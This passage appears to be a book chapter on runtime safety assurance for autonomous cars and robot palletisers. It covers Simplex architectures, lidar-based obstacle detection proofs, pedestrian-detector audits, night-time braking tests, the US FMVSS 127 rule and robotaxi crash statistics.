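The humanoid in Ding and colleagues' cell relies on its most complicated software to stop in an emergency. Engineers can instead leave the everyday work to the complicated software and give control of the stop to a component simple enough that they can prove how it will behave under stated conditions. If that component doesn't use labels, a wrong label can't affect its behavior.

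### Letting a simple component overrule a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered this arrangement under the name Simplex. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha uses the example of two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the list but can't add, delete or change items. A small checker then tests whether the list is in order and arrived on time. If so, the system uses it. If not, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct, however badly the fast program behaves.

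A machine often can't check whether a movement command is correct, but it can check whether it could still recover after carrying the command out. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor must hand control to the backup while the backup can still prevent the collision. Sha describes a similar principle in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, could handle.

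The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part and the simple part always runs on time. Engineers normally also verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

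A monitor of this kind needs the location of each obstacle, such as a wall or another aircraft. If it gets those locations from a network that has missed a person, it will approve a path through that person.

### Avoiding everything solid

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to perception. The design has a mission layer, which is ordinary self-driving software with neural networks, and a safety layer, which finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry alone. The safety layer compares its obstacles with the mission layer's list and brakes if the mission layer has missed one that the car might hit.

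The safety layer needs only class-agnostic detection, for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose the obstacles cover the regions *O*₁ to *O*ₘ of the road. The car avoids them all if its position *x* is outside *O*₁, outside *O*₂ and so on, which is the same as

*x* ∉ *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ.

The right-hand side is the union of all the obstacles. Labelling a person as a box does not change this union, and neither does merging the person with a box behind them, so the set of safe positions stays the same.

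Other details are unnecessary too. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. The safety layer can ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, because the car would reach the nearer one first. Underestimating an obstacle's distance makes the car brake early, but overestimating it may cause a collision. Bansal and colleagues therefore limit how far the safety layer may overestimate a distance and put no limit on underestimates.

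The published design covers only obstacles that the mission layer fails to detect. If the mission layer detects an object but mislabels it or predicts the wrong path, the safety layer doesn't intervene. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes while the mission layer is missing the deer. Once the mission layer detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving or stopping might cause a worse crash.

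The design might therefore not have helped in Tempe, where the software detected the woman but mispredicted her path. It would also fail to protect a worker whom a palletiser's network had labelled as a carton, because both layers would detect an object in the same place. To make the machine independent of labels, the engineer has to let the safety layer act on the obstacles it detects, whatever the mission layer has found.

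### From an obstacle's height to a speed limit

A rotating lidar contains a stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle. The line between the points hit by neighbouring beams is level on a flat road and vertical on an upright surface. The Depth Clustering algorithm treats a point as part of an obstacle if the slope of this line changes by more than a set angle, here 10 degrees. Bansal and colleagues proved that the algorithm always detects an upright obstacle hit by two neighbouring beams, and they derived an extra condition for cases where only one beam hits it.

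The gaps between beams widen in proportion to distance, so a low object far away can fall between them. To get a usable limit, Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above the exact, jagged one. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *h* at distance *x* if

*h* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the settings.

This gives a maximum distance at which the car is sure to detect an obstacle of a given height. Subtracting a safety margin leaves the distance *D* in which it must stop. If the system takes *L* seconds to react and the car brakes at a rate *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*). Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

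*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

The following table uses invented values. The lidar has a range of 75 metres, *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds and keeps a margin of one metre.

| Obstacle | Height | Certain detection within | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 m | 75 m (the lidar's range) | 26.7 m/s (96 km/h) |
| Small child sitting | 0.5 m | 40 m | 19.2 m/s (69 km/h) |
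| Person lying down | 0.2 m | 10 m | 9.0 m/s (32 km/h) |

For the sitting child, 0.5 = 0.01*x* + 0.1 gives *x* = 40, so *D* is 39 metres and the speed is √(0.25 + 390) − 0.5. The calculation is the same whether the obstacle is a child or a crate of the same height.

The proof holds only if each beam returns a clear signal from the first surface it hits, which may not happen with very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar on one of Waymo's self-driving cars. Finally, at least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. For that lidar, the proof therefore excludes obstacles closer than 6.7 metres, which other sensors have to cover.

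Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In the invented example, haze would cut the range to 7.5 metres and the highest safe speed to about 27 km/h. Dense fog would cut the range to 0.75 metres, less than the safety margin, so the car would have to stand still.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The program then groups the points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms. Bansal and colleagues have not analysed those steps in the same way, and a noise filter could in principle remove a real obstacle.

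### Tests on road data and in simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each obstacle once for every frame it appeared in. After removing those too close to the lidar and those the car could not hit within the time it needed to stop, they had 7,565 left.

An automatic comparison found 7,402 of these and flagged 163 as possible misses. The team inspected the 163 by hand. In 153 cases, they judged the hand-drawn box to be larger than the real object or misplaced. The other ten were consecutive frames of one vehicle that the algorithm had detected but split in two. The team concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing.

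If the 7,565 cases were independent, zero misses would support an upper bound on the miss rate of about one in 2,500. But they come from only 16 scenes, and zero failures in 16 scenes is compatible with failures in up to 17% of scenes. The test is therefore better evidence that the geometry works on real data than that misses are rare. The claim that misses are rare depends on the proof and its conditions.

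The simulations placed a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 5 to 40 metres per second. They compared the mission layer alone, a car that braked from the first moment, and the full design with the obstacle deleted from the mission layer's output. Ten repetitions of each combination made 2,400 runs. The formula gave a safe speed of 17.71 metres per second, about 64 km/h.

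Below that speed, the full design had the same outcomes as the car that braked from the start, including some collisions. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop at the simulated braking rate, so no system could have prevented a collision when the obstacle was 10 metres away. Above the safe speed, the full design collided more often than the car that braked immediately, which is consistent with the theory.

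The speed limit depends on accurate inputs. Bansal and colleagues calculated it with a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the worst delays they measured in the safety layer's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that number lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second. A similar error about the brakes or the lidar's range could change the limit much more.

### When the safety layer may use a network's output

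Braking for every nearby obstacle can make a car almost unusable. A network could tell the safety layer which obstacles are in the car's own lane, but safety engineers normally keep unverified information out of a verified component. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) worked out when the safety layer can use such information without losing its guarantee.

Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function could spread to another. The safety layer may use a learned function if no chain of arrows connects that function with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection, for example, qualifies if it and the obstacle detector don't use each other's output. The safety layer may not use a function that feeds the detector, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the layer meant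 to catch its errors. They also exclude functions that use the detector's output, since these would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

The theorem rules out accidents caused by a failure of the obstacle detector alone, assuming that the safety layer's checks are sound, the car starts in a state from which it can stop safely, the sensors work and the obstacles don't move. It does not cover cases where lane detection also fails.

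Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when the lane and obstacle detectors both fail. Suppose a lane fault and a missed obstacle each lead to an accident half the time when nothing intervenes, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. If both detectors fail, the formulas give an accident probability of 75% with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

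Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator with a parked obstacle that the network had missed. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's lane, released the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignored the rest. Each result comes from ten runs.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in every run | Finished 10 of 10, in 10.5 s on average |
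| Perception Simplex | Stopped in every run | Finished 1 of 10, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped in every run | Finished 7 of 10, in 15.1 s on average |

The improvement from one run to seven is unlikely to be chance, although ten runs can't measure its size precisely.

The safety layer can also send information the other way, giving the planner the missed obstacle's location and requesting a new path instead of braking at once. It then checks the new path. In a second simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs in which an obstacle was in its lane. The other car could not use this option because its network could not accept the extra information. Nobody has yet tested both directions together in one vehicle.

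### People lying on the ground

A person lying down may be only 20 to 30 centimetres high. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the team behind Perception Simplex, reports that the minimum detectable height for Waymo's lidar stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres. That guarantees detection of almost everyone standing or sitting within that range, but not of someone lying 75 metres away. The simulated car had a coarser lidar, and its safe speed implies that it was sure to detect the back of another car, 75 centimetres high, only within about 21 metres.

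One answer already in the theory is to set the speed limit for the person lowest to the ground that the car might meet. In the worked example, this reduces the limit from 96 km/h to 32. A lidar with more beams would allow a higher speed. The car would also brake for more kerbs and litter, because these can be as high as a person's arm or leg.

Driving slowly is not enough to protect people close to the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes a fault in Zoox robotaxis. A vehicle that had stopped, or was moving at less than half a metre per second, could in rare cases set off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. A safety layer could guard against this by keeping a record of every nearby obstacle until a sensor shows that the space is empty. The car would then stay stopped if it lost track of a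 person.

The geometry is easier in a palletiser's cell, where a ceiling sensor views the full length of a person lying on the floor. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the lidar proof to air taxis, using a simplified rule under which two consecutive laser returns from an obstacle guarantee its detection.

### People move and boxes do not

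The speed limit in Perception Simplex guarantees safety only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. A person is more likely than a box to move into the road, so a label helps predict where an object might be a second later.

A safety layer can do without the label by assuming every obstacle might move like a person. In the worked example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second takes 2.1 seconds to stop. In that time a person could walk 3.4 metres at the standard 1.6 metres per second, or run 10.5 metres at 5 metres per second. The car would have to slow down for every lamp post and parked bicycle within the assumed distance of its path. If the car is travelling at 5 metres per second, it stops in 1.1 seconds, and the distances shrink to 1.8 and 5.5 metres.

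*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* similarly recommends assuming a high speed for any obstacle whose speed the system can't measure reliably. Labels then affect how often the car slows down unnecessarily, but its safety doesn't depend on them. An engineer can relax the assumption for objects that a surveyed map shows to be fixed, but relaxing it because a network has output "box" would make a person's safety depend on the label again.

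### A robot that has to touch things

The argument about the union of obstacles assumes that the car's destination does not overlap with any of them. A palletiser's destination is a solid box, so the argument fails as it stands. The arm has to avoid every object except its target, which leaves the region

(*O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ) \ *T*,

where *T* is the space the target occupies and the backslash means "except".

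If the designer fixes *T* as a pick-up area 60 centimetres long on the conveyor, the safety layer can treat anything solid outside it as forbidden. A worker anywhere else in the cell then stops the arm, even if the network labels them as a carton. The remaining danger is that part of a person is inside *T*, where the label still matters.

As with muting, the machine can treat anything within *T* as a person until it has positive evidence of a carton. Physical measurements are better evidence than a network's label. The machine could compare the object's weight and dimensions with those of the expected carton, and stop if they don't match. If 600 cartons arrive each hour and 1% fail the test because of a dent or an open flap, the arm stops needlessly six times an hour.

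But confirming that a carton is present doesn't rule out a person. According to the later police account of the 2023 death in Goseong, the man was holding a real box. The machine must therefore establish that *T* and the arm's path contain the expected carton and nothing else. Sensor resolution limits how well it can do this, since a hand lying flat on a carton adds only two or three centimetres to the carton's height.

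Sensors for body heat or radio tags could provide separate evidence of a person, but they can miss someone who is covered up or has no tag. They should therefore be able to stop the robot arm but never authorise it to move. Putting the tags on cartons instead is safer in one respect, because a missing tag then stops the arm, but someone may still have a hand on a tagged carton.

Limiting the grip force would reduce the harm from a mistake. A gripper that holds a carton between two plates must press on each side with a force of at least *mg*/(2*μ*), where *m* is the carton's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. If *μ* is 0.4, a 5-kilogram carton needs 61 newtons on each side and a 30-kilogram carton needs 368 newtons. A gentle grip may be enough for a robot that sorts small parcels, but not for one that stacks heavy sacks. A suction gripper avoids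 squeezing, but the arm can still press someone against a conveyor, so the arm's force needs a limit too.

Physical separation is the most dependable way to protect people from a palletiser. Cartons can enter through a tunnel longer than a person's arm, so nobody outside can reach into *T*, and muting can let finished pallets out. This protection depends on dimensions that anyone can check with a tape measure. It doesn't protect technicians inside the cell, who need the power locked off.

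A robot that hands tools to a worker or lifts a patient can't use separation, because its task requires it to come close to a person or touch them. Instead, it has to rely on limits to its speed and force, which restrict the work it can do.

### What overrides cost

Some users will not tolerate a safety system that intervenes too often. F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and in May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot thought a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

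The designers therefore let it intervene only at the last moment. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they counted an intervention as acceptable if less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up.

Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm and a miss is serious. A palletiser is more like the lift, but its operators can also lose patience with false alarms and bypass the safety layer. If they do so during 1% of the time that people are within reach, the layer fails to protect about 1% of those people, however good its sensors are. Reducing false alarms can therefore protect people as well as save time, provided the added misses do not outnumber the prevented bypasses.

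The usual override is also crude, because it stops the machine regardless of what happens next. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier safety filters focus on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and proposes checking whether the vehicle can still finish its journey. On a busy road, it may matter more to check whether stopping is safe.

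### Faults that both layers share

Two layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one person in a million. But if a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as fog, both miss about one person in 10,000, 100 times as many.

In the Synergistic Simplex tests, the learned network and the safety layer both used lidar. A surface that absorbs the laser light could therefore prevent the safety layer from detecting a person and also reduce the data available to the network. The network still had camera images, but the guarantee doesn't include any protection they add. Radar or a pressure-sensitive floor would be less likely to fail at the same time as lidar.

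Lane detection and obstacle detection both came from one network, TransFuser++, which used the same images and lidar data for both. Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent because neither output feeds the other, but a defect in a shared part of the network could make it miss a person and misplace the lane at the same time. The safety layer might then detect the person but place them in the next lane, and release the accelerator instead of braking. The theorem would not apply in that case, because it assumes that lane detection is working.

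Vehicles on the road already use a similar design. Zoox (2026) describes an extra collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe. According to a job advertisement, Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), the checker combines geometric, interpretable algorithms with deep learning. The learned part may detect obstacles that geometry alone would miss. It can safely add obstacles to the geometric layer's list, although this causes more false alarms. If it can also remove obstacles, the proof for the geometric layer no longer covers a person whom the learned part removes.

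## What tests and field records show

The proofs for a safety layer assume a working sensor, sound brakes and obstacles of a known minimum size. Finished systems must also work when those assumptions are only roughly true, so researchers have run detectors on labelled street images, driven production cars at dummies and counted the crashes of driverless fleets.

### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

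An audit compares a detector's miss rates for different groups of people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* ran eight detectors on 34,720 images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians with marked joints. The table gives the overall miss rates of four of the detectors.

| Detector | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
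| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

At a threshold of 0, every box counts, so the people still missed had no matching box. Even the best detector missed 1.2% of people this way, which is 120 times a limit of one in 10,000. The columns aren't a fair comparison between detectors, because a score of 0.5 can mean different things for different detectors.

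The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. The last bias matters most on a road, because a driver usually sees someone crossing in front of the car from the side.

Hidden legs also made detection harder. At a threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was out of view, but only 4 points higher when the left eye was hidden. This doesn't prove that the network relies on ankles, because an ankle is often hidden by a parked car that also covers much of the body, whereas an eye disappears whenever someone turns their head.

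Evidence on age, sex and skin tone is older and more limited. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites earlier studies in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, missed women 1.19% more often than men, and were 2.8% less precise for people with darker skin in low light. It did not label these characteristics itself, so its results cannot show whether the gaps have closed.

The gap between women and men may be partly chance, because the study that found it had fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians in each data set. If half of 5,000 pedestrians were women and the detector missed about 20% of all pedestrians, random variation alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.1 percentage points. The figure for children is large enough to take more seriously. The same study also found stronger biases at night.

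The choice of images can also hide a gap between adults and children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* counted only people at least 60 pixels tall. At a distance where a 1.7-metre adult is 90 pixels tall, a 1.1-metre child is only 58, so the audit excludes the child. The children who remain are therefore closer to the camera, on average, and easier to detect.

Wheelchair users are so rare in driving data that it is hard to measure how often detectors miss them. *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users* (Katare, Noguero and colleagues, 2025) names people with impaired mobility as especially under-represented, but its experiments covered pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The networks detected the rarer of these classes less well. Resampling, adding altered copies of images and penalizing some training errors more than others raised one network's average overlap between predicted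 and real boxes from 71.3% to 75.6%. That average can rise even if detection of the rarest group does not improve.

If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a collection of 194,909 pedestrians would contain about 195 wheelchair users. Even if a detector missed none of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, and higher if the same person appears in several images.

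Audits count labels in single images, and the gap between groups in injuries could be larger or smaller than the gap in labels. Suppose a detector misses 5% of adults and 10% of children in each frame, and a car has five frames in which to respond. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the detector misses a child in all five frames 32 times as often as an adult. If it misses each person in either all five frames or none, it misses children twice as often as adults.

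Processing speed also matters, but miss rates don't measure it. Zhang and colleagues made a detector up to 30% faster at similar accuracy by concentrating on the part of the image where the object had last appeared. The robot then had time to process more frames, which they calculated cut one detector's average probability of collision in critical situations by 11%. Their formula assumes that frames are independent.

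### Driving at dummies in the dark

A track test covers everything from the camera to the brakes. Kidd and Spivey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, tested the automatic emergency braking of three 2023 cars at night (*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, 2024). An adult-sized dummy crossed the road as each car approached at 40 km/h. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, white, a reflective jacket or reflective strips placed to help drivers recognise a walking movement.

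The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the dummy in reflective strips. With no street lighting and the dummy in black, the Mazda slowed by 30% on low beams and 68% on high beams. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection software too brittle to handle how varied people look at night.

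The Honda's result also shows that a good rating may cover only a narrow range of conditions. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the CR-V had an "advanced" rating in IIHS's regular night test, whose dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Road workers and cyclists choose reflective clothing because they expect drivers to see it.

For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American Automobile Association tested newer cars in a similar scene, with low beams and no street lighting. Each car made five runs at 40 km/h towards a dummy in ordinary clothing.

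| Car | Avoided the dummy | Braked but hit it | Did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry, 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tesla Model 3, 2025 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Honda Accord, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chevrolet Malibu, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models hit it in all 16 runs without braking. That improvement is too large to be chance, but the results for individual cars are much less certain. A car that avoided the dummy in all five runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 45%.

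High-visibility clothing did no harm by day but had mixed effects at night. In the night tests, the Accord hit the dummy in all five runs without a warning or any braking, the Camry avoided it every time, and the Malibu improved from one success to three. The Accord's drop from two successes to none could easily be luck, but it is more convincing alongside the earlier test, in which another Honda failed to slow down for reflective strips.

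In only three of the eight failures in ordinary clothing did the car not brake at all. In the other five, it braked too late, which can happen because it detected the dummy late or because its designers required more certainty before braking. The Tesla warned the driver about 25 metres from the dummy but braked only about 3 metres away, and in its four successes it stopped with less than half a metre to spare.

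Even with full braking, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The Tesla could stop because it had already slowed to about 31 km/h. It had probably slowed because the test driver released the accelerator after the warning, as the procedure required. A driver who ignored the warning might have hit the dummy. The test therefore partly measured how the car and an attentive driver work together.

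Crash records are consistent with the older cars' poor test results. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made almost no difference on dark roads, according to Carrier Management. AAA notes that about 77% of the pedestrians killed in the US in 2023 died at night.

### The American braking rule

Nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds now have automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported in December that manufacturers had completed a voluntary programme to install it. The government's rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, specifies how well it must work.

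*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published online in the eCFR, requires a car to avoid touching the dummy in each scene below.

| Scene | Dummy | Highest test speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks across from the right | Adult | 60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Runs across from the left | Adult | 60 km/h | Day |
| Walks out from behind parked cars | Child | 50 km/h | Day |
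| Stands in the lane, facing away | Adult | 55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Walks along the lane, away from the car | Adult | 65 km/h | Day and dark |

The distances in the rule imply that the child dummy comes into view about 1.6 seconds before impact, when a car at 50 km/h is some 22 metres away. The car needs about 10 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road, so the system has roughly 0.9 seconds to detect the dummy and start braking.

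Testers may pick any speed in the permitted range, so manufacturers can't as easily tune a car to a few known runs. But the dummies and scenes are fixed, and the road is always dry, with no rain or fog. The child dummy appears only in daylight. Because the tests are this limited, a car could pass all of them and still fail to respond to a road worker in reflective strips.

Zero contact is also a demanding standard for a system that sometimes fails at random. A car that avoids the dummy 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without touching it. But 20 clean runs are weak evidence by the standards of machine safety, because a car that fails to protect one person in 20 can still achieve them.

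Manufacturers have to meet the rule from 1 September 2029. In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a proposal to postpone the deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. The regulator said that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

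Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a road-safety group that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, counting crashes between vehicles as well as those with pedestrians. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the main manufacturers' association has also challenged the rule itself in court, and its president said the rule would make cars more expensive and "endlessly" frustrate drivers.

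### When the false alarm causes the crash

A car that brakes hard when nothing is in its way can be hit from behind. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead. Six alleged a collision with minor injuries. Complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens, since many drivers never file one and others may misjudge why the car braked.

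False alarms can also lead companies to disable or limit the braking that protects people. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could make them brake unexpectedly. Before it had a fix, Tesla switched off automatic emergency braking on affected cars. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's developers had also designed their system to suppress hard braking for a second to avoid false alarms.

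FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, partly addresses both needless braking and drivers turning the system off. Manufacturers may not give ordinary drivers a switch that turns the braking off, with exceptions such as towing. The standard also includes two false-alarm tests at 80 km/h, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. Real roads contain many more things that can trigger a false alarm, and NHTSA is now asking for data on how often cars brake needlessly and how dangerous that is.

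These harms belong in the cost of a false alarm, and including them lowers the cost ratio, λ. In the earlier example, a miss costs $1.42 million on average and a needless stop costs $1. If one in 1,000 needless hard stops by a car also causes a $20,000 crash, that adds $20 to the average cost of a needless stop. If one in 100 leads someone to disable a system whose future protection is worth $1,000, that adds another $10.

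| Harms counted in a false alarm | Average cost | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | $1 | 1,420,000 | 0.0000007 |
| Lost time and crashes | $21 | about 68,000 | 0.000015 |
| Lost time, crashes and disabled systems | $31 | about 46,000 | 0.000022 |

With these invented figures, the ratio λ falls by a factor of 31, but the threshold stays far below 0.5. On a crowded motorway, λ could fall much further. If one needless stop in ten caused a crash costing $100,000, λ would be about 142 and the threshold about 0.007. A palletiser has no traffic behind it, so the only risk that applies is that someone disables the system.

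As with the palletiser's pause, a milder response from the car can have a lower threshold than hard braking. The American rule's false-alarm tests allow gentle braking, as long as the extra braking stays below 0.25 g. Braking just under that limit slows a car by almost 9 km/h in one second.

### Pedestrian injuries and driverless fleets

Fleet records include direct counts of injured people. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, compared its cars' crash record over more than 220 million driverless miles, through March 2026, with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

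Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, or 87 fewer crashes. Quartz (2026) reports the same percentage for the 220 million miles. Waymo's two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 94 such crashes and Waymo had six or seven. Waymo therefore had one every 30 to 40 million miles, compared with one every 2.4 million for human drivers.

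Six or seven crashes are enough to establish the direction of the difference. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 97%. Waymo found a similar reduction, 92% over 56.7 million miles, in an earlier paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal.

The comparison is less informative about perception, because a driverless car doesn't drink or look at a phone, and it may drive more slowly. Suppose someone steps out 20 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It stops in about 14 metres from 40 km/h but needs about 24 metres from 55 km/h. With the same detector, only the slower car stops in time. The crash counts also leave out people the software missed who were not in the car's path.

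The results may not carry over to icy roads or to another company's sensors. About 90% of the driving was in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, where snow is rare, according to Waymo's mileage figures. Quartz also mentions analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

Six or seven crashes are also too few to show whether the cars protect everyone equally. If wheelchair users accounted for one in 200 pedestrian injuries involving human drivers, the benchmark would predict about half a crash involving a wheelchair user. The cars could therefore record none even if they protected wheelchair users no better than human drivers do, or even worse. A detector audit is better suited to finding such a gap, although it does not measure injuries.

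### How many miles are enough?

The rarer an event is, the further a fleet has to drive to establish how often it happens. American traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million.

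A small test fleet would have needed decades or centuries to drive these distances, but they are now achievable. Waymo has reported driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace, its total would have passed 250 million miles by the end of May 2026.

Showing that a fleet kills fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do takes more driving. AAA estimates that 7,318 pedestrians were killed in 2023, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so one pedestrian dies for about every 440 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death. At four million miles a week, it would reach that total more than five years after March 2026. A fleet that drives only in cities would probably need fewer miles, because cities have more pedestrians and the human rate per mile is likely to be higher there.

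All these figures assume that the fleet is much safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were only 20% lower, showing the difference would take about 4.5 billion miles, or more than 20 billion for pedestrian deaths alone. Showing a reduction in injuries takes far fewer miles. At the human rate implied by Waymo's figures, about seven million miles without injuring a pedestrian would have been enough. But deaths tend to involve higher speeds than injuries, so the two rates may not fall by the same amount.

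Software updates complicate the argument because a new version may bring back an error that an old one had overcome. If a version stays in use for six weeks, the fleet drives 24 million miles with it. Human drivers would injure about ten pedestrians over that distance, so a version as bad as human drivers would probably be noticeable in the injury count. But the expected number of pedestrian deaths at the human rate is only about 0.05, so even a version several times as deadly as human drivers could pass unnoticed.

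Makers of factory robots could pool their records in the same way. A single palletiser would need about a century to record the 375,000 people required for the most lenient IEC 61508 band, but a thousand identical machines would record that many in about five weeks. The owners would still need a second sensor or a human reviewer to find the people the machines missed, and the result would hold only for workplaces like those in the records.
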